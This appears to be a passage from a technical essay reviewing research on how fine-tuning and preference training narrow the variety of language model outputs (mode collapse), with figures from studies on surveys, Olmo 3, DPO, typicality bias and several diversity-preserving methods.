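Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested that. They trained Llama 2 7B on the distributions of answers to 3,229 questions and tested it on about 500 others, many of them on new topics. They measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match people's. Fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.173 to 0.106, while the distance between two samples of the same people was 0.031. Fine-tuning closed about 43% of the gap between the original model and that human figure for groups that weren't in the training data, such as people over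 65, and 47% for groups that were. What the model learned therefore applied fairly widely, but its answers were still much further from people's than the two human samples were from each other.

### A million or so programs

To study answers longer than a survey's single letter, Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of solutions that people submitted to programming contests. Two programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers measured structural similarity instead, counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. They ignored comments and variable names. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem.

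| Model | *R* before | *R* after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.035 | 0.971 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.637 | 0.974 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.844 | 1.003 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.740 | 0.915 | 43.1% | 67.4% |

All four medians moved closer to 1, two from above and two from below, though Gemma 2's was already very close. The later figures come from training on the whole collection, up to 1.6 million programs, so they don't show that a few thousand examples would be enough, as they were for the surveys.

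The ratio covers only programs that Python can parse, so the first figure for Qwen3.5 4B is based on about one in seven of its outputs. The models also used different default settings. The similarity score doesn't measure whether a program solves the problem, so a model could match the variety of human solutions with programs that don't work.

### What a majority label throws away

Suppose a company asks a hundred people how to answer each of a thousand customers, and every time 55 choose a short reply and 45 a long one. If the company keeps one person's choice per customer, picked at random, the disagreement about any single customer is lost, but the whole set still reflects it, with about 550 short replies and 450 long ones. If the company keeps the majority choice, all thousand replies are short, and collecting more data the same way won't add any long ones.

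Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. They scored a network's predictions against the full distribution of people's votes, with a lower loss meaning a closer match. Training on the full distribution gave a loss of 0.510. Training on one randomly chosen vote per photo, redrawn on every pass through the data, gave almost the same loss, 0.505. Training on the majority vote gave 0.728.

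Training on one vote per photo did increase the loss when the researchers kept the same vote for many passes. The loss rose to 0.546 when they changed the vote every 5 passes and to 0.669 when they changed it every 50. A network that repeatedly sees only one answer to a question can learn to treat it as the only possible answer.

Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) made the same comparison for text in *Learning to vary*, using 2,687 unfinished passages. About 40 people had guessed the next word of each. After "There are now rumblings that", the most common guess was "are", but only about one person in six chose it. Others wrote "can", "sound", "shake" or "someone". The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' guesses and people's.

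| Fine-tuned on | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word in the original text | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Comparison: another group of people | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses was clearly best for Mistral, an assistant whose answers had been much too uniform before fine-tuning. For GPT-2, an old base model, it was barely better than training on the most common guess. The most common guess seemed to help mainly with passages that leave little choice, where nearly everyone guesses the same word. Training on the original word didn't help at all, perhaps because the author of a passage knows where it is going and a reader doesn't.

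About 16 guesses per passage gave GPT-2 nearly the whole benefit, though it was trained on roughly 1,900 passages. The fine-tuning may also make models worse at completing factual statements. Groot and colleagues tested the models on 55 statements that each had one correct final word, and Mistral completed 59% correctly before fine-tuning and 13% afterward. Much of that loss may have nothing to do with the variety of the guesses, since fine-tuning on the original words also lowered the score, to 23%.

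Majority labels did badly on surveys too. When Suh and colleagues trained their model only on each group's most popular answer, the distance between its answers and people's was 0.163, hardly better than with no training. Majority labels don't seem to make up for this with better accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with full distributions on three classification tasks. With full distributions, the KL divergence from people's judgments was 32% lower on average, and accuracy was about the same on two tasks and higher on the third.

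### More questions or more answers?

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between collecting more questions and collecting more answers to each. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, split the random error in the training loss into two parts. With *N* questions and *K* answers to each, its variance is

$$\frac{V_{\text{questions}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{N\,K}$$

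where the first *V* is how much the loss differs between questions and the second is how much it differs between answers to the same question. If the two are equal, going from one answer to four cuts the variance by 37.5%, but no number of extra answers can cut it by more than half. The best number depends on how much answers vary and on how expensive questions are. If a new question costs ten times as much as a new answer, the formula recommends about three answers each for one set of programming problems and about one for a set of ordinary chats.

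Seven assistants fit unseen answers better each time the researchers doubled the number of answers per question, from 1 up to 16. Four paraphrases of a question, each with a different answer, worked as well as one question with four answers. This fits the survey result, where models apparently learned from similar prompts. But four paraphrases with nearly identical answers gave about 80% of that improvement, so most of the improvement may have come from having four times as much text.

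How the developer picks the answers also matters. Amin and colleagues found that random selection preserved the original spread, while keeping only the highest-rated answers led to the least varied outputs and the worst fit. Suppose half of all acceptable replies are short, and a reviewer rates every short one slightly higher than every long one. If she keeps the better of two random candidates, 75% of the replies in her training set will be short, and this rises to 99.9% if she keeps the best of ten.

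## Olmo 3: how the choice of training examples narrowed the answers

Survey answers can teach a model how much people disagree, because many different people gave them. Developers often fine-tune assistants on answers that other language models wrote, and select those answers for being correct or helpful. They usually don't check whether the answers vary as much as they should. If the answers are all alike, a model that learns them perfectly will give similar answers too.

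Outsiders can rarely check this, because most companies don't publish their training data or the intermediate versions of their models. The Allen Institute for AI published both for the models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter models to measure how varied the answers were after each stage of training.

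### Three routes from one base model

All the models in the study descend from the same base model, by three routes that the researchers call lineages.

Models in the Think lineage write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples, whose reasoning and answers came from two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then did preference training on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

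The Instruct lineage went through the same three stages, but its models answer directly. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples contain no written reasoning, include conversations about using software tools, and come from a wider range of sources. The developers started this fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model because that led to better scores on standard tests.

The six models in the RL-Zero lineage skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for math, programming, following instructions or a mixture of these.

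Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 models 15 tasks, including summarizing articles, writing programs, solving math problems, telling stories and discussing questions on which people's values differ. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. The researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

Their main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt, which is zero if all 16 answers mean the same thing. They also converted these distances into an effective number of different answers. Separately, they counted distinct words and phrases, correcting for length, and used a classifier to judge whether answers contradict one another.

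### Different stages, similar results

The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Fine-tuning the Think model on the two teachers' answers removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the later stages hardly changed the total loss. The Instruct model's variety was 38% below the base model's after fine-tuning and fell another 23 percentage points in preference training. Both models ended with about a third of the original variety. On average, 16 answers from the base model counted as about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

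Since the Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, its second round of fine-tuning must have increased variety, from 38% of the original to 62%. Fine-tuning on approved outputs can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. But on two tasks, following formatting instructions and answering varied requests from real users, the Instruct model's answers were more alike after fine-tuning than the Think model's had been.

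Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in the Think lineage and reduced it in the Instruct lineage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had little variety left to lose. This may not apply to other models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) traced the same three stages in the earlier OLMo 2 and found that variety fell at each stage, including the last one.

RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks because most of these models had barely improved, and a model that has hardly changed will vary about as much as before. On grade-school math, they answered between 50% and 61% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

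One RL-Zero model did change a lot after extra training on code. It solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test that the base model nearly always failed. Its answers overall were as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike in meaning than the base model's few correct ones. This is only one model and one test, but it suggests that skipping the first two stages doesn't guarantee variety once a model has learned to do the task well.

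### New words for the same answer

The models that lost variety of meaning didn't necessarily lose variety of wording. In the Think lineage, the wording score rose from 0.42 to 0.58 on average, although it fell on five tasks, mostly in math and programming. The contrast was greatest for stories, where the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model that kept naming Zeus in different words showed the same pattern.

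I wouldn't make too much of the increase in wording variety, however, because part of it may come from less repetition within each answer. Small base models sometimes get stuck repeating one sentence, which lowers their score on this measure. When *I've Seen How This Goes* compared OLMo 2 answers of similar length, variety had fallen on both the same wording measure and the measure of meaning.

Answers can also differ in meaning in several ways. The classifier scores a set of answers above 1 if they contradict one another more than they agree. The stories scored 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so the plots still differed even though their embeddings were close together. On questions about values, Think lost 78% of its variety by the embedding measure but still scored 1.04 for contradiction, while Instruct fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't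 tell whether Think's answers reflected several points of view or were just inconsistent.

### Turning off the written reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers may tend to reach the same conclusion every time, whatever examples it learned from. To test this, the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section.

Switching the reasoning off made little difference to the final model's variety, or reduced it, on 12 of the 15 tasks. It also lowered accuracy from 93% to 75% on grade-school math and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, so a user can't undo it by switching the reasoning off.

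Without reasoning, variety roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, and for summaries of Reddit posts it returned to more than 90% of the base model's level, so their claim that variety didn't recover on any task is too strong. But an AI judge preferred Think's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and only 50% without it. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from summaries that are bad in different ways.

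### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

If a model gives sixteen different answers to a sum, at least fifteen are wrong, and losing those is an improvement even though it reduces variety. Losing variety is a problem when several answers are good and the model stops giving most of them.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two on tasks where a program can check the answers, by measuring variety once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. Their results for instruction following and programming are very different. In IFEval, the instruction-following test, an answer is correct if it meets requirements about its form, such as a minimum length. In HumanEval, the programming test, an answer is correct if the code passes a set of tests.

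| Test | Answers compared | Base model | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | All | 0.349 | 0.154 |
| IFEval | Correct only | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| HumanEval | All | 0.411 | 0.093 |
| HumanEval | Correct only | 0.123 | 0.091 |

On IFEval, variety among all answers fell by 0.195 and variety among correct answers fell by 0.178, or 91% as much. Nearly all the loss was therefore unwanted, meaning the model gave fewer kinds of acceptable answer. On HumanEval, the same calculation gives 10%, so the loss came mostly from wrong programs disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues' own estimates are 83% for IFEval and less than 10% for HumanEval. For math, they estimate that 57% to 64% of the loss was among correct answers.

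The HumanEval figure probably makes the narrowing look more harmless than it was. Correct answers can be compared only when a model gives at least two to the same problem, which the base model rarely did. Its 0.123 presumably comes from the easiest problems, which may have only one obvious solution. On MBPP, a programming test on which the base model did better, correct programs also became more alike in structure. The average structural difference between them was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think, on a scale where 1 means two programs share no structure.

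Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't separate the two kinds of loss. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Some of the base model's variety was probably incoherent rambling. But the judge compared one story with another, so it couldn't detect when a model kept telling nearly the same story. The post-trained models are therefore the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but not clearly for a magazine editor who needs sixteen.

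Variety among correct answers also has a practical use. People often ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. On grade-school math, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but the benefit also differs between models that are equally accurate. On an algebra test, Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on math both got about 49% right on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

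### Did the examples cause the narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of variety, and they advise developers to use more than one or two teachers. This is plausible, but the Olmo 3 lineages differ in many ways besides the number of teachers, and nobody designed them to test its effect.

Math makes up about 40% of the Think fine-tuning examples but an eighth of the Instruct ones. The two models' preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts also differ. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as sources for Instruct, but Ettinger and colleagues report that they replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also reused science examples from the Think set after removing the reasoning. Instruct may therefore have had fewer independent sources than the comparison suggests.

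For many math and programming prompts, the developers also included up to 16 different solutions in the Think data. Judging by the survey experiments, this should have protected variety. But sixteen solutions from one teacher may all use the same method, and the developers kept only the programs that passed their tests. Measuring how varied the training answers were would help to settle this, but Karouzos and colleagues measured only the models' outputs.

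A more basic problem is that the Instruct model was trained from the fine-tuned Think model, so we can't tell from the study what the Instruct examples would have done to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained an early Instruct model without the Think stage, but they report only its test scores, which were about three points lower on average. Comparing the variety of that model's answers with the Think model's would be a much fairer test.

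Still, one comparison is more informative, because the fine-tuned Instruct model was made by giving the fine-tuned Think model another round of training. With Think's reasoning turned off, both models answer directly. On algebra, both got 56% right, but the average distance between correct answers was 0.058 for Think and 0.110 for Instruct. On grade-school math, where Think was slightly more accurate, the distances were 0.055 for Think and 0.098 for Instruct. Neither differences in accuracy nor written reasoning in the output can explain these gaps. The additional examples almost certainly made the correct answers more varied. It remains unclear whether this was due to the number of sources, the mix of subjects, or the lack of reasoning in the examples.

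A developer could test the advice about teachers by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with answers from a single teacher and the other with the same number of answers from ten teachers. Larger models would also be worth testing, because in most of the comparisons in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

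Even if more teachers do help, the benefit may not last through the rest of training. The Instruct examples restored a good deal of variety, and preference training then removed almost all of it. In both lineages, many of the preferred answers used in preference training came from a single model, Qwen3 32B, which may partly explain why two such different sets of fine-tuning examples led to nearly the same result. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that better data can delay the loss of variety but can't prevent it, and that developers would also have to change what the training rewards.

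## Preference data: what choosing one answer over another conveys

Preference training, which removed much of the variety from Olmo 3's answers, uses choices between two answers rather than approved examples in the usual sense. A choice between two good answers looks exactly like a choice between a good one and a bad one.

Suppose the manager sees a short and a long draft for the same customer and picks the short one. She may have been willing to send either, she may find the long one unacceptable, or she may dislike both and pick the one that wastes less of the customer's time. The record is the same in all three cases, and training on it makes the short reply more likely relative to the long one. If she would have sent either, the model learns to avoid a reply she considers fine.

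### What the labels record

| What the manager thinks | Approve or reject | Choice | Choice with ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good, short slightly better | Approve both | Short wins | Probably a tie |
| Short good, long bad | Approve short, reject long | Short wins | Short wins |
| Both bad, short slightly better | Reject both | Short wins | Probably a tie |

Approve-or-reject labels distinguish all three cases, but they don't show which of two approved drafts is better. A tie shows that two drafts are about equally good, but not whether either is good. None of these labels shows how often she wants each kind of reply.

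In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each answer in a pair on a five-point scale and then pick the better one. Annotators could say how much better it was, or that neither answer was valid, but they couldn't call the two equally good. The researchers wanted them to commit to a choice and look closely at small differences.

The preference choices added information beyond the ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. But for 22% of all pairs, the annotators' choices averaged out to no preference, and the researchers left these pairs out of the training data because they might add noise. That makes sense for a program that has to learn which answer is better, but it also discards the pairs that most clearly suggest a request can have two equally good answers.

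Developers commonly discard pairs of similar answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 dropped such pairs, and that the developers of Qwen2 paired the most preferred answer with the least preferred. Both teams used direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without first building a separate reward model.

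Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep the close pairs. In one experiment, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and labeled the slightly better translation as the winner, the model translated worse. Versions of DPO that allow a pair to be labeled a tie avoided this loss. With both methods, adding tied pairs kept the model closer to the one it started from.

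In theory, a recorded tie between two answers leaves the ratio in which the model gives them unchanged, rather than teaching it to give both equally often. If the model already writes nine short replies for every long one, a tie between a short reply and a long one keeps the ratio at nine to one.

### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer *y* has a reward *r(y)*, and the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

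$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If the rewards differ by 0.1, the answer with the higher reward wins 52.5% of the time, and if they differ by 1, it wins 73%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so two excellent answers could get the same rewards as two terrible ones. Comparisons therefore can't show where acceptable answers end and unacceptable ones begin.

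Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *D* is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

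$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this training still matches a distribution. But that distribution, π\*, can be much narrower than the range of answers people would approve.

To compare two answers, we can divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

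Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the short and the long reply, and the short one's reward is 0.1 higher. If β is 0.02, the exponent is 5, and the short reply becomes about 148 times as likely as the long one. People would choose it over the long one only 52.5% of the time, but the trained model writes it 99.3% of the time.

| β | Short reply compared with long | Share of short replies |
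|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times as likely | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

At a β of 1, the model would give each answer as often as people prefer it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically use values from 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the ideal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Even if people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the ideal model uses one of them nearly every time.

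These figures describe perfectly optimized models, and real training usually stops well before that point. But they show why collecting more preference data may not help. In the survey experiments, training on more answers brought the spread of the models' answers closer to people's because that spread was the training target. With preference data, estimating the rewards more accurately can bring the model closer to a target that is too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues similarly point out that biases shared by annotators don't disappear as the dataset grows.

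### A preference for the familiar

The manager's slight preference for short replies is real, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people also tend to choose whatever sounds more familiar, even when it's no better. They call the resulting pattern in preference data typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and judge statements that are easy to process to be truer.

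One study tested whether people prefer more typical answers using HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by the average log-probability per token that a base model gave it. In predicting which answer people found more helpful, typicality had a fitted weight of 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A weight of zero would mean that typicality made no difference.

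An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human annotators.

However, two equally correct answers may still differ in quality. Clear, well-organized writing is probably easier for a base model to predict, and people have good reason to find it more helpful. Some of the apparent bias toward typical text may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear text. The four additional datasets are even weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't match those answers on correctness.

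To calculate what the bias would do, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into true quality and a bonus for typicality with weight α:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the formula for the ideal model adds a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The original formula already contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ once, so the exponents add up:

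$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their shares. For example, a starting model might tell three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, the cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, or about 78%, 17% and 5% after rescaling to sum to 100%. The first joke becomes more common and the other two become rarer, even though nobody judged the first one funnier.

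The fitted weights must be converted before they are used in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while γ applies to the probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 50 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.011 on the total. If β is 0.1, γ is about 1.1, and the most common joke's share rises from 50% to 52%. If β is 0.01, its share rises to 68%. If β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, its share rises to 99.8%. The effect of the same bias therefore depends heavily on β, which the annotators never see.

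### Is it the data or the objective?

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a more fundamental cause of mode collapse than any fault in the training method. GX-Chen and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that optimizing the training objective concentrates outputs even when the data are perfect.

They argue partly from the exponential effect of small differences in reward, but they also consider answers with exactly the same reward, as when a program gives every correct solution 1 and every wrong one 0. The exponential factor then cancels out, and the ideal model keeps the starting model's ratio between two correct answers, whatever the value of β. With equal rewards, the three jokes would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Training wouldn't make them less varied, but it wouldn't help a good answer that the starting model rarely gives.

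In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained to output either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned nothing. Across various values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. In most, that number was 1, which the starting model was more likely to write.

No annotator's taste was involved, so mode collapse can happen without typicality bias. But the theory doesn't fully explain the result, because the ideal model would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, and a few runs apparently settled on the less likely number. Something about the training process, such as chance early results that later training reinforced, probably contributed.

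Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and describes the penalty as counteracting collapse. An example in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the second view. In the example, people like two of three possible answers almost equally and strongly dislike the third. A model that maximizes reward with no penalty will always give the answer that people like slightly more.

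A stronger penalty would bring back the other good answer, so it's hard to call the penalty the cause. But Slocum and colleagues are right that a single number, β, controls both how varied the outputs are and how closely the model follows its starting point. A developer who raises β to get more variety also gives up some of what the model learned from the preferences.

The explanations based on the data and on the objective are compatible, since γ depends on both α and β, but an experiment could separate them. A developer could collect many answers known to be equally good and plot each one's log-probability after preference training against its log-probability before. If typicality bias is at work, the points should follow a line with a slope of 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1. Without the bias, the slope should be 1. Small differences in reward would scatter the points around the line,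 and the scatter should grow as β gets smaller.

The developer could also train a second model on pairs in which the winner and the loser are equally typical. If its answers stayed varied at the same low β, the data would be the main cause of the narrowing, but if they narrowed just as much, the main cause would be the objective. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in preference data and the narrowing in models' outputs, but they connect the two mainly through their formula.

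### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If preference training has only made a model favor its most typical answers, a user may still be able to get the others by asking differently. Verbalized sampling is a way to do this without any training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. A program can then pick one according to the stated probabilities.

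Zhang and colleagues argue that even a completely collapsed model could produce varied outputs this way. Such a model always answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke. It answers a request for a list with the most typical list, which still contains several jokes, and a request for a distribution with the most typical distribution, which can approximate how often the base model would tell each joke.

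They tested this on models from several companies, with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes and 30 outputs per prompt. By a measure based on embeddings, verbalized sampling made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
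|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking the model for a plain list produced almost all of the improvement for jokes, but for poems and stories, most of the improvement came only when the model also had to state probabilities.

Asking for probabilities doesn't always help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers to a question, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o, allowed up to 100 answers, had a coverage of 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, stating probabilities helped slightly. Probabilities may matter more when there is no obvious list of answers, as with poems.

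Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to Tülu 3 70B at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so much of the narrowing came before preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout. This is good evidence that preference training hid much of the variety without destroying it.

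The basic version somewhat reduced writing quality, though less in larger models. Versions that ask the model to reason first, or that spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

The manager could use this method to get more varied drafts, but the variety would come from what the model learned in pretraining. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for naming each of the 50 US states were close to how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Matching web text wouldn't help the manager if she wants half of her replies to be short and most customer emails on the web are long.

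### Changing the reward or the penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest changing the rewards so that the ideal model gives all good answers equally often. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, starts by setting a quality threshold. Among the answers above it, the one that the starting model is most likely to write becomes the anchor, *z*. Every other answer *y* above the threshold gets the reward

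$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

The bonus exactly offsets the answer's lower starting probability. If the three jokes each have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, their new rewards are about 1, 1.05 and 1.09. The ideal model then tells each joke a third of the time. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards, so the model still learns to avoid them.

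On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with the new rewards produced both numbers about equally often. The results for open-ended questions are less clear. Ordinarily trained models averaged 3.9 or 4.0 distinct answers per question, while two versions of the new method averaged 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure based on embeddings showed no improvement. The new method earned higher scores from a reward model that wasn't used in training, so the added variety apparently didn't reduce quality.

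Equal probabilities are a natural choice when examples mark a boundary, but they can be wrong when examples are meant to show a spread. Giving each text the same probability also doesn't make each kind of text equally likely. If there are a hundred good ways to write a short reply and a million good ways to write a long one, a model that gives every good text the same probability will almost always write a long reply.

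Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead. The KL penalty combines cross-entropy, which keeps the model's outputs plausible by the starting model's standards, with entropy, which keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate weights. If people prefer answer *y* to its only alternative with probability *p(y)*, and λ is the weight on entropy, the ideal model is

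$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,p(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

Ordinary preference training is the special case in which λ equals β. In the example where 80% of people prefer one answer and the starting probabilities are equal, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers that answer's share from 99.9999% to about 94%. At a λ of 1, its share is 80%, the same as the share of people who prefer it.

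Matching people's choices isn't always desirable. If a fifth of annotators pick the wrong answer to a sum, the model shouldn't give that answer a fifth of the time. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, annotators disagreed in 37% of cases, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. The method worked best with λ between β and 1.

A higher λ works much like a higher temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of one token at a time. When the researchers raised the ordinary temperature to 1.4, one of the model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into bits of computer code. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning wrote varied stories that remained mostly coherent. It combined quality and variety better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures, though more refined sampling methods matched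 or beat it on three.

Variety also helped with the hardest math problems when a model could make 128 attempts. The new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school questions, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium ones, presumably because the most likely approach was usually right.

### Choosing unusual winners

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual training method but changes how the preferred and rejected answers are selected. For each request, the model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model or a simple rule scores them. The preferred answer is the most unusual of those with high scores, and the rejected answer is the most common of those with low scores. A threshold sets how far below the top score the preferred answer can be.

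In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every answer in the required format got the same score, so both the preferred and the rejected answer were acceptable. The method therefore deliberately trains the model against some acceptable answers because they are too common.

The researchers had each model generate 10,000 people and reported the number of different names as a share of the valid answers. Fewer than half of the original model's answers were valid, which makes its share look high, so the table gives approximate counts instead.

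| Model | Valid answers | Different first names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 4,551 | 1,390 |
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | 255 |
| Llama after ordinary DPO | 9,999 | 1,160 |
| Llama after Diverse Preference Optimization | 9,980 | 5,190 |

Ordinary DPO more than doubled the number of valid answers but reduced the number of different names. It had learned only from pairs of valid and invalid answers, so this is another case of narrowing that annotators' taste can't explain. (Both trained models in the table generated new answers throughout their training. When the researchers used a fixed set of answers instead, ordinary DPO narrowed the names less.)

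The share of unique entries, averaged over names, cities and occupations, was 54.1% with the new method and 8.5% with ordinary DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this as a 45.6% increase in diversity, but the increase was 45.6 percentage points, which made the share more than six times as high.

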